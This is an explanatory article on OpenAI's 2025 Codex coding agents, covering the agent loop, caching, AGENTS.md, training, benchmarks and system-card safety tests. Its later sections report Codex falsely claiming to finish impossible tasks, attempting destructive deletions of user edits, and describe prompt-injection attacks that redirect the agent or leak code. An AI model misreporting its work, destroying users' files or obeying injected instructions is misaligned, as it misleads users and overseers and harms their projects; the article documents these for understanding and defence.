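# OpenAI's Codex coding agent of 2025: Codex CLI, codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex

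## What OpenAI called Codex in 2025 and how the agent works

In 2025, OpenAI gave the name Codex to a family of coding agents made up of a terminal program, a cloud service inside ChatGPT and, later, an extension for code editors. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes a task. For example, if a programmer types "fix the failing test in the invoice module", the agent finds the test, runs it, changes the code and runs the test again.

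OpenAI (2021) had already used the name Codex for a model descended from GPT-3. That model turned plain-language requests into code and powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI made it by further training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on code. Its researchers gathered 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Programmers, or software they built around the model, had to run the code it wrote and deal with the errors. OpenAI shut those models down on March 23, 2023, three days after giving notice, according to its *Deprecations* page.

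OpenAI's reuse of the name Codex confused people from the start. Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, counted four OpenAI products called Codex by mid-May. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* listed the 2021 model's training data and private beta among the highlights of the 2025 launch. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, also quoted a warning to the model from the prompt that OpenAI shipped with the terminal program: "Don't confuse yourself with the old Codex language model".

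The releases of 2025 came in this order:

- **April 16:** Codex CLI, an open-source agent that runs in the terminal on the user's own machine. Willison likened it to Claude Code, the agent that Anthropic already had on the market.
- **May 16:** Codex cloud, a research preview for ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. It ran on codex-1, a version of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI had trained further for software engineering. The same day Codex CLI got a new default model, codex-mini-latest, which OpenAI had adapted from the smaller o4-mini.
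- **June 3:** access to Codex cloud for subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan, along with optional internet access for the agent.
- **August 27:** an extension for the editor VS Code and its offshoots, and a single ChatGPT account joining terminal, editor, cloud, GitHub and phone. The date comes from an OpenAI post that Neowin's *OpenAI Codex gets a major update* reproduced.
- **September 15:** GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for agentic coding. It became the default for cloud tasks and an option for local ones.

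OpenAI removed codex-mini-latest on February 12, 2026, and GPT-5-Codex on July 23 from its API, the interface other software uses to call its models. The agents remained available and used newer models. By then, the name "Codex", originally that of a model, mostly referred to the software around one.

### One request through the agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) described the Codex harness as of January 2026, when it had features that the first versions lacked. The terminal program, the cloud service and the editor extension share the same core harness.

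Suppose a programmer opens Codex CLI in a project folder and asks it to fix a failing test. The harness gathers the material for a prompt, and the model receives it in this order:

1. a system message, which OpenAI's server supplies;
2. definitions of the tools that the model may call, such as a shell for running commands, a planner, web search and any outside tools that the user has connected;
3. instructions written for the particular model, which come bundled with Codex CLI;
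4. a message describing which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask permission;
5. optional standing instructions from the user's configuration and from other files, with the more specific ones later;
6. the current folder and the type of shell;
7. the programmer's request.

Each message has a role, which determines its weight regardless of where it appears in the prompt. System messages have the most weight, followed by developer messages, user messages and the model's own earlier replies. For example, the programmer's request comes last but has the user role, so it has less weight than the permissions message in item 4, which has the developer role.

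The server converts all this into tokens, word pieces that each correspond to a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens in reply. These form either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the first tool call might be a command to run the test. The harness runs it on the programmer's machine, adds the call and its output, including the error text, to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. The next tool calls might search the project, open the file that the search found, edit it and rerun the test. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) illustrates a bug fix in Codex with much the same sequence.

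The harness also carries the model's reasoning forward from one call to the next. The user's side holds this reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt.

The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I fixed the rounding error and the test now passes". Control then returns to the user. Bolin calls everything from the request to that closing message one turn, however many tool calls it took. The model can stop whether or not the test passes, so a turn can end with a broken fix or a question. The output of the last test run is better evidence of whether the fix works than the closing message.

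### The growing prompt, caching and compaction

Every tool call lengthens the prompt, and in the design that Bolin describes the harness sends the entire prompt again each time. Take a session of 100 tool calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens, and ignore the opening prompt. The request after the first call carries 1,000 tokens, the next carries 2,000, and the last carries 100,000. The total is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,000 × (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050,000 tokens.

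So the harness sends about five million tokens to build up a conversation of a hundred thousand. The total grows quadratically, so doubling the session to 200 calls roughly quadruples it, to 20.1 million. InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* measured the effect on short coding tasks with simulated tool outputs, including the repair of a failing test, which took 12 to 17 tool calls. With GPT-5.4, the data in each request rose from 2 KB to 38 KB over ten model calls, and an average task sent a total of 176 KB.

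Running the model takes more resources than network traffic does, and prompt caching reduces the computation required. As the model reads a prompt, it computes an intermediate state for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. According to OpenAI's documentation, the server can save those states and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. In the example, each request repeats the previous one and adds 1,000 tokens at the end. With perfect caching, the model processes only the added tokens, for a total of 100,000 over the session instead of 5,050,000. Bolin therefore describes the computation as linear, though "roughly linear" is safer because the model still uses the stored states of all earlier tokens to process each new one.

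Caching reduces the bill by less than it reduces the computation, because OpenAI charges for cached tokens too. OpenAI's *codex-mini-latest* page lists $1.50 per million input tokens and $0.375 per million cached ones. At those rates, the input for the 100-call session costs about $7.58 without caching and about $2.01 with it, of which $1.86 is for rereading old tokens. Long sessions get a larger discount on most models since GPT-5.6, for which OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal rate to save tokens and a tenth of the normal rate to reread them. That would cut the session's input cost to about an eighth of what it would be without caching.

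Prompt caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical. If the user switches models or adds a tool during a session, an early item changes and the server must process everything after it again. OpenAI's engineers once caused this by accident with a bug that made Codex list outside tools in an inconsistent order. When the user changes folder or permissions mid-session, the harness now leaves the original message unchanged and appends a new one with the update.

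Caching does not enlarge the context window, the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, input and output together. For codex-mini-latest that was 200,000 tokens, which 200 calls of the size above would fill. The harness makes room by compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter stand-in. If it compacts the conversation from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 after 100 calls, the next 100 calls send about 6 million tokens in total instead of 15 million. However, the new history no longer matches the old prefix, so the cache has to build up again from the point of change.

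In an early version, the user had to type a command to start compaction, and the model wrote a summary in ordinary language. By January 2026, Codex compacted conversations automatically once they passed a set length, using a dedicated OpenAI service that returns an encrypted item instead of the summary. Bolin writes that this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. OpenAI's documentation describes it as opaque and not meant for people to interpret, so users can no longer check what the agent has kept or dropped.

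Bolin's description of the harness resending the full history went out of date within months. The harness had worked that way because OpenAI wanted each request to be self-contained, partly for customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a persistent connection on which the server holds the recent conversation in memory and the harness sends only what is new. Yu and Nathan report that most Codex traffic soon moved to this connection and that agent loops ran up to 40% faster. In InfoQ's test, the change cut the data sent per task from 176 KB to 32 KB and the time by 29%.

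### Local work and cloud work

Codex CLI works directly on the files in the programmer's folder, using the software already installed on the machine. The programmer watches the session, answers the agent's requests for permission and can follow up immediately. Codex cloud works in the background on a copy of the files and suits jobs that the programmer would rather hand over.

In May 2025, users started a cloud task from the ChatGPT sidebar by picking a GitHub repository (a project's store of code and its history), typing a prompt and clicking "Ask" for a question or "Code" for a change. "Ask" made a read-only copy, which Willison noted started faster. For "Code", the service loaded the repository into a new container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. A setup script written by the user installed the other software the project needed, and then the agent began its loop, which at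 launch ran without internet access. OpenAI also published the instructions for building its standard container, so developers could see what it contained.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task typically took 1 to 30 minutes, and the user could watch its progress. The agent then saved its changes inside the container and returned a diff, a list of the lines it had added and deleted. The user could ask for revisions, copy the changes to a local machine or open a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before anyone merges the changes into the project.

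Codex returned a written report along with the diff. The report cited line ranges in files or in the terminal log, so a reader who doubted that the tests had passed could check the test output. The log records what happened in the container, but the model writes the citations itself, and OpenAI had to instruct it to make sure the line numbers were correct. The company still called it "essential" for users to review all the code by hand.

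Each task had its own container, so a user could start several at once without one agent overwriting another's files. Two tasks that change the same lines still conflict when someone merges the results. OpenAI recommended running several narrow, well-defined tasks at once. Its own engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive jobs such as renaming, restructuring code and writing tests.

### AGENTS.md and the codex-1 system message

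An agent that starts fresh on each task does not know a team's conventions, so teams can write them down for it in AGENTS.md, a text file in the repository. The file describes how the code is organized, which style to follow, and which commands run the tests. OpenAI published the full system message for codex-1, which explains how the model should treat these files.

An AGENTS.md file applies to the folder that contains it and everything beneath that folder. For each file the model changes, it must follow every AGENTS.md that applies to that file. If two of them conflict, the more deeply nested one takes precedence, and instructions in the prompt override both. For example, if the AGENTS.md at the top of a project specifies long, descriptive variable names and another in the "payments" folder specifies short ones, the agent should use short names in "payments" and long ones elsewhere, unless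 the user requests something different in the prompt.

Under the strictest rule, codex-1 must run all the automatic checks listed in an AGENTS.md after its last change and try to make them pass, even when it has only edited documentation. This can be slow, and OpenAI points out that a user in a hurry can tell the agent to skip the tests. The message also covers Git, the system that records versions of the code. The model must commit all its changes (save them to the project's history) and must not create new branches or alter existing commits.

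OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how the Codex harness collects these files. It starts at the top of the project and works down to the current folder, taking at most one instruction file from each folder and joining them in that order. The nearest file comes last and so overrides the others. By default Codex stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, so a long general file near the top can leave no room for the specific ones meant to override it.

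### From the May preview to the September release

OpenAI itself listed the May preview's limitations. Codex cloud could not take images as input, which made it less useful for designing web pages, and users could not correct the agent while it was working. Handing a task to a remote agent also took longer than editing interactively.

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) announced that users could now attach screenshots and design sketches in the terminal, the editor and the cloud. The cloud agent could also open a browser, look at the page it had built, revise it and attach a screenshot to the result. The announcement does not mention a way to redirect a cloud task midway. As a partial substitute, developers could open a cloud task in the editor extension and finish it there with the context intact.

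OpenAI began keeping containers ready for reuse and reports that this cut the median completion time of cloud tasks by 90%. This suggests that most of the typical wait had been spent preparing the container rather than on the model's work, but OpenAI gives no breakdown. Codex also began finding and running common setup scripts without the user's help. OpenAI rebuilt Codex CLI, adding a to-do list for longer jobs, web search and support for outside tools.

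The September release also added code review to Codex. Once a team turned the feature on for a repository, Codex reviewed each pull request when its author marked it ready, and anyone could request a review by writing "@codex review" in a comment. Codex compared the author's description of the change with the diff, traced the effects through the rest of the code and could run the tests. If it recommended a fix, the team could ask it in the same thread to write one. OpenAI advised teams to use Codex in addition to their human reviewers.

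## How codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex were trained and how well they coded

### Turning o3 into codex-1

OpenAI made codex-1 by training o3 further with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of software environments. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI wanted the model to write code that looked like a human programmer's and suited human reviewers, follow instructions closely, and rerun tests until they passed.

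o3 could already program well by one standard. Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast interview, that OpenAI's models beat almost everyone at the company in programming contests. But they were not that good at producing code that a team would merge. A contest entry only has to give the right answers. A patch at work also has to match the style of the code around it, come with tests and carry a description that colleagues can follow. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, compared o3 to a precocious graduate who had never worked on a team, and the extra training to the first three years on the job.

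Wang found it hard to build training environments for the model. The agent checks its work with unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, and many real projects have few of them. When Wang and Embiricos considered using the code of Embiricos's former startup as a training environment, they found it had no unit tests. The team had to generate realistic environments itself, and it trained codex-1 in the same kind of container that customers later used. Even after training, codex-1 sometimes stopped after half an hour on a large task and replied that it did not have enough time.

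OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the number and origin of the training tasks, or how it calculated the reward. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the reward depended on passing tests rather than on style, or who or what judged style. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), a later post by OpenAI researchers, partly explains the grading for GPT-5-Codex and its successor. It says that OpenAI grades generated code in training with automated checks designed to catch every possible mistake, even if this causes false alarms.

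### The codex-1 scores

OpenAI's main public benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The model gets the report and the code but not the tests used to check its fix. OpenAI left out 23 tasks that would not run on its systems. It ran codex-1 with up to 192,000 tokens of context and at medium reasoning effort, the setting customers got.

DeepLearning.AI's *Your Robot Dev Team* reports that codex-1 solved 72.1% of the tasks in one try and 83.8% within eight tries, compared with 69.7% and 83.6% for o3 set to high effort. In December 2024, o1 had scored 48.9%, according to Vaughan's *From Codex to GPT-5.4* (2026), a history on a blog for Codex users.

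Of the 477 tasks, codex-1 solved about eleven more than o3 when each model had one try per task, but only one more when each had eight. A gain in reliability can produce this pattern. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in eight tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^8. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 percentage points to the one-try score but raises the eight-try score only from 99.6% to almost 100%. The near-tie at eight tries therefore suggests that codex-1 had become more reliable on problems o3 could sometimes solve, but could solve few that o3 could not.

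This reading fits OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), which reports that the added training data emphasized human-like style and safety and did not substantially change what the model could do. SWE-bench Verified does not grade style, so it could not measure much of what the training was meant to improve. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged codex-1, which ran at a lower effort setting than o3.

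Eight attempts help a user less than the benchmark suggests, because the user has no hidden tests to identify the correct one. Embiricos described an engineer who gave Codex the same animation bug four times at one in the morning before the launch, and only the fourth attempt worked. It is easy to see whether an animation plays properly, but much harder to spot a wrong rounding rule in an invoice among four plausible patches.

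OpenAI also tested the models on tasks from its own engineering work. Codex-1 scored 75%, compared with 70% for o3 and 67% for o4-mini, both at high effort. Its five-point lead over o3 is about twice its lead on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI has not published the tasks, so outsiders cannot check how closely they resemble those codex-1 was trained on.

### GPT-5-Codex and its variable effort

OpenAI says the training tasks for GPT-5-Codex included building whole projects from scratch, adding features and tests, debugging, reviewing code and large-scale refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. OpenAI again did not disclose the model's training data, size or reward. In *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex*, Willison (2025) at first called the model a fine-tuned GPT-5, then withdrew the description because OpenAI says only that it is a "version of GPT-5".

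The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation* reports that GPT-5-Codex scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified (74.5% against 72.8%) and much higher on OpenAI's refactoring test (51.3% against 33.9%). One task in that test comes from Gitea, an open-source project, and involves changing 3,541 lines in 232 files to pass a variable through the program. Willison thought the refactoring result was hard to evaluate without details of the test, though it did show what OpenAI had worked on.

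The May and September scores on SWE-bench Verified are not directly comparable, because OpenAI repaired its systems in between and began running all 500 tasks. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 tasks in August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and 72.8% on all 500 in September. If nothing else changed, it solved about 357 tasks in August and 364 in September, so it solved only about 7 of the 23 restored tasks.

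codex-1's 72.1% corresponds to about 344 tasks. On the full set it would have scored 68.8% if it failed all 23 restored tasks and 73.4% if it solved them all. GPT-5-Codex is ahead either way, by one to six points. Some of that lead may come from longer thinking, since codex-1 ran at medium effort and at least the September refactoring scores came from high effort.

In daily use, the bigger change was how long the model worked. OpenAI sorted its employees' turns by the number of tokens the model generated. In the lightest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the heaviest tenth, it spent about twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing and testing. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils new model GPT-5-Codex optimized for agentic coding*, GPT-5-Codex itself adjusts how long it reasons, even partway through a task, without a separate router that passes easy requests to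 a smaller model.

These figures do not show that GPT-5-Codex used fewer tokens overall. Saving 937 tokens on a small request matters little if a 50,000-token job grows to 100,000. OpenAI also gave no figures for the 80% of turns in between. On small requests, the main benefit is speed. OpenAI saw the model work for more than seven hours on a large task and deliver a working result, but did not report how many runs of that length failed.

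### Training the code reviewer

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex separately to review code, with priorities opposite to those of its training-time checks. A reviewer that raises many false alarms soon gets ignored, so Trębacz and colleagues favored precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall (the share of real bugs found). They wanted comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

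Suppose a missed bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. One with a 30% chance loses 6 minutes on average (18 − 10 − 14 = −6), so the reviewer should leave it out.

OpenAI had experienced engineers judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The engineers found fewer incorrect or unimportant comments from GPT-5-Codex than from GPT-5. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, got a similar result when it switched models. CodeRabbit's *GPT-5 Codex* reports about 32% fewer comments, 35% higher precision, and a score of 64%, up from 60%, on the company's set of 25 hard cases.

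One weakness is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of those on pull requests made entirely by Codex cloud. When Trębacz and colleagues cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its ability to find known bugs fell faster for Codex's code than for human-written code. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to evade its own review.

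### Pull requests on GitHub

Public pull requests provide evidence about Codex's coding that OpenAI did not select. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests from five coding agents. Codex accounted for 411,621 of them, although Codex cloud had been out for only five weeks when the collection ended on June 22, 2025. The analysis covers the 7,122 pull requests in the dataset from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

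In those projects, maintainers had merged 65.3% of Codex's pull requests and 76.8% of those written by people. But more of Codex's were still open. Among closed requests, the rates were about 75% and 83%, which narrows the gap from 11.5 points to about 7. Codex did better than people on documentation (88.6% against 76.5%) and worse on new features and bug fixes. Agents' changes were also generally simpler, altering the code's branching structure less often.

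Researchers later extended AIDev to projects with more than 100 stars and to July 30, 2025, so its Codex figures still predate GPT-5-Codex. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) uses all 33,596 pull requests in this larger set. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses only 7,156, all closed and with a review or comment from someone other than their creator.

| Agent | Li and colleagues, 500+ stars | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, 100+ stars | *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, with outside feedback |
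|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

Codex is first in every column, but a merge rate depends heavily on what happens before the pull request is opened. LogicStar, which tracks these rates, warns that Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves, whereas Copilot opens drafts without asking. Suppose two equally capable agents each write 100 patches, of which 60 are good. If one agent's users see the diffs first and discard 30 of the bad ones, 60 of its 70 pull requests are merged, a rate of 86%. The other agent submits all 100 patches, and its rate is 60%.

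This filter can explain much of Codex's lead over Copilot and perhaps over Devin, which also works through its own bot account. It explains less of the lead over Claude Code and Cursor, which, like Codex, open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them (Russo 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*). The mix of work is a likelier reason for Codex's lead over those two. In Li and colleagues' sample, new features made up half of Claude Code's pull requests and 28% of Codex's, while 21% of Codex's were documentation, which maintainers accept more readily. When only pull requests with outside feedback are counted, Codex's lead over Claude Code shrinks from 24 points to 6. That count includes only 139 Claude Code pull requests, so the remaining difference could easily be chance.

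Many agent pull requests were merged with little recorded review. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening, and that agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as people's to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. A quick merge may mean that a developer had already read the patch in ChatGPT. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's characteristics were the most important group of factors in whether a Codex pull request was merged.

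Rejections are an equally poor measure of bad code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 cases by hand and attributed only 35.7% of rejections to clear failures by the agent. They attributed another 31.2% to the project's workflow and found no visible reason for the rest.

By 2026, Codex no longer led Claude Code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the odds of a merge were 1.9 times as high for Claude Code as for Codex, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Codex remained significantly ahead of Copilot and Devin. Projects had also become stricter about reviewing agent pull requests. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share that got no review fell from over 50% in the months after May 2025 to about 12% by February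 2026, close to the human rate of 14%.

Merged code can still be changed or removed later. Vaughan (2026), in *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal*, cites research by Pham and Ghaleb in which named elements that agents added to code lasted a median of 3 days before someone changed or removed them, compared with 34 days for elements added by people. Vaughan cautions that developers may give agents more experimental work. The figures cover agents in general, not Codex specifically.

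### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the bug report. One required a new function to be named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features not requested in the report.

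Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that had to rely on the bug reports alone might score no higher than about 84%. Codex-1 and o3 both reached about that score after eight tries. This ceiling may partly explain why their scores were so close. If so, the close scores are weaker evidence that the two models could solve the same problems.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the benchmark's problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. Given a fragment of one bug report, it reproduced the original human fix. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI did not report this test for codex-1 or GPT-5-Codex, so the effect of contamination on their scores is unknown. The research group Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".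 Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 tasks, while OpenAI has used 477 and 500.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. *Codex CLI SWE-Bench Scores and Benchmark Results Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) put Codex CLI at 56.8% on SWE-bench Pro in April, when GPT-5.3-Codex led that benchmark. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the lower score does not indicate a decline. OpenAI also used its own harness, so the score is not comparable with those from the standard one. OpenAI has since moved Codex to newer models, and the 2025 scores no longer indicate how well it codes in late 2026.

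## What the two system card addenda tested and concluded

OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each major model. For codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex, it wrote shorter supplements, called addenda, to the cards for o3 and GPT-5. The codex-1 addendum, released the day Codex cloud launched, is organized around four risks: a user could ask for something harmful, such as malware; the agent could make coding mistakes; it could claim to have finished a task when it had not; and instructions hidden in the text it reads could make it act against its user.

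OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not publish the number of cases in each. A score of 0.98 could mean one failure in 50 cases or 100 in 5,000, and the larger test would give a much more precise estimate. The addendum covers only codex-1 in the cloud and has no scores for codex-mini-latest, the Codex CLI model.

### Harmful tasks

OpenAI's existing training led its models to refuse coding tasks that served crimes other than malware development, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. For codex-1, the company added a more detailed malware policy and generated artificial training examples that combined prompts, code and environment settings. Some legitimate work, such as programming the kernel (the core of an operating system), uses some of the same techniques as malware, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain high-risk requests, give only background or defensive help with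 others, and avoid refusing ambiguous ones too readily.

codex-1 refused 97% of the requests in a large synthetic test and 98% of those in a set developed by OpenAI's policy experts. OpenAI did not report how often it refused legitimate work. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both tests, so the scores cannot show whether the training struck the balance OpenAI wanted.

The cloud container had no internet access while the agent worked, so the agent could not flood a website with traffic or break into a remote system. A user could still copy malicious code out of the container and run it elsewhere. To guard against this, OpenAI relied on the model's refusals and two new automatic monitors, one for malware requests and the other for prohibited tasks in general.

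OpenAI also tested codex-1 on ordinary chat requests in 13 categories of prohibited content. It scored between 0.96 and 1.00, slightly below o3 in six categories and level with it in seven. On StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), codex-1 scored 0.98 and o3 scored 0.97.

### Coding mistakes

Codex can write buggy or insecure code, and the addendum does not measure how often codex-1 did. The safeguards for this risk limit the damage. From its container, the cloud agent cannot delete files on the user's computer, and without internet access it cannot wipe a remote database. But if the user misses a security hole in review, the container offers no protection once the code is in use.

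OpenAI later began measuring one serious mistake, destroying a user's work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. Even a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead a model to delete work permanently. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

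### False claims of completion

In early tests, Codex often claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. For example, when OpenAI asked it to modify code that did not exist, it often reported making the change. A user who believes such a report may think a program has been fixed or is already running when nothing has happened.

OpenAI responded by training the model in altered real environments and artificial ones where key files were missing or the container held a different project from the one in the request. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI penalized the model for reports that did not match its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing files, limits of the environment and its own uncertainty. On a synthetic set of such cases, the share in which the model correctly reported that it could not complete the task rose from 0.15 to 0.85.

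The remaining 0.15 is the share of these cases in which codex-1 still failed to give a correct admission, not the share of all its reports that were false. Suppose a team assigns 1,000 tasks, of which 40 are impossible as written. At the early rate, 34 of the 40 would end without a correct admission, and at the later rate 6 would. Those six could look just like the successful tasks, so the user still has to check the changes and the test log.

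The real rate could also be higher, because the test cases were of the same general kind as the training cases and a missing file is fairly easy to notice. The score is weaker evidence about subtler failures, such as a fix that passes the available tests but leaves the bug in place.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can influence a coding agent without access to the user's account by placing instructions where the agent will read them, for instance in a comment inside a software library that the project uses. OpenAI trained codex-1 to ignore such instructions. In a test OpenAI built for the Codex environment, the model ignored 98% of the attacks.

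OpenAI's examples from this test are fairly mild. Some attacks were meant to make the agent abandon its task, and others to make it do something specific later, such as give "HACKED!" as its final answer. OpenAI worries about leaked code, deleted data and backdoors (hidden ways into a program), but it does not report whether the model resists attacks aimed at these harms equally well.

A 2% failure rate can matter a lot when there are many attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability 0.02, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

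1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of fifty attacks succeeds would be about 5%. The calculation assumes that real attacks are as hard to resist as those in the test and that their outcomes are independent. Fifty copies of the same text would probably succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure could have a better than 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

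A successful injection also does harm only if the agent can carry out the injected instructions. The May version of Codex cloud had no internet access, so the agent could not send stolen code anywhere. It could still write a backdoor into its proposed changes, and the user would have to notice it.

### Internet access from June 3

Network isolation was one of OpenAI's safeguards against three of the four risks, all except false claims of completion. On June 3, 18 days after launch, OpenAI let users turn internet access on. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), this allowed Codex to install and upgrade software packages and run tests that need outside resources. An agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs a package the user forgot to include. OpenAI later explained that users had said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves.

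The new safeguards relied more on the user's choices. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, access is off by default and users enable it separately for each environment. They can restrict it to approved domains and to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS web requests, which normally retrieve information rather than send it. OpenAI also advises users to review the agent's output and work log.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report on GitHub. The user asks Codex to fix the bug, but the report contains a command that sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. If Codex runs the command to reproduce the bug, it leaks the code. With OpenAI's preset list of approved domains, Codex could still read the report because github.com is on the list, but it could not upload the commit because the outside server is not.

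Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, called OpenAI's approach sensible but warned that any of the 71 domains then on the preset list might offer a way to leak data. He therefore supported limiting the types of request as well. This limit would only partly prevent leaks, since a GET request can carry data in the web address.

OpenAI added a note about internet access to its launch announcement but did not revise the addendum. The addendum and its web page are still dated May 16, 2025, and still describe a container with no internet access. That description remained accurate for users who kept the default setting. OpenAI covered optional internet access in its September addendum, 104 days after introducing the option.

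### Local sandboxes and approval modes

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) also covers Codex on the user's own computer, where a mistake or an attack can reach personal files. The operating system enforces the sandbox there. On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, a built-in feature that restricts what a program can do. On Linux, in 2025, it combined seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the kernel, with Landlock, which limits its access to files. By default, the sandbox blocked network access and allowed edits only inside the current workspace, normally the project folder.

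If a command failed because of these limits, the user could approve running it outside the sandbox. The September release of Codex CLI had three approval modes:

- **Read-only:** Codex could read files but needed explicit approval to do more.
- **Auto:** Codex could edit files and run commands in the workspace, but needed approval to act outside it.
- **Full access:** Codex could read files anywhere and run commands with network access, without asking.

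In Auto mode, for example, Codex can edit a project's invoice code and rerun its tests without asking, but it needs approval to change a settings file elsewhere on the computer. The user gets fewer requests this way but still has to judge each one correctly. A user who approves every request gets little more protection than in full access mode.

OpenAI has since changed the design. By December 2025 it had added a Windows sandbox, and according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Linux now uses the tool bwrap together with seccomp. Users can also have a second agent review approval requests. This agent checks for signs of data theft, destructive actions and attempts to weaken security, and the requested action does not run if the review fails or times out. OpenAI has patched publicly disclosed faults in the sandbox, so users need to keep the program up to date.

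### What changed in the September tests

The September addendum repeats two of the four main Codex tests from May.

| Test | codex-1, May | GPT-5-Codex, September |
|---|---|---|
| Refused malware requests, expert set | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Refused malware requests, synthetic set | 0.97 | not reported |
| Correctly said it could not complete a task | 0.85 | not reported |
| Ignored prompt injections | 0.98 | 0.98 |

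The missing false-completion test is the more important gap. GPT-5-Codex could work alone for hours, and a user has more to check after a long job. Without a score, outsiders cannot tell whether it was more or less honest than codex-1 about tasks it could not do. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a section on deception in coding, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has one called "Blocker Deception".

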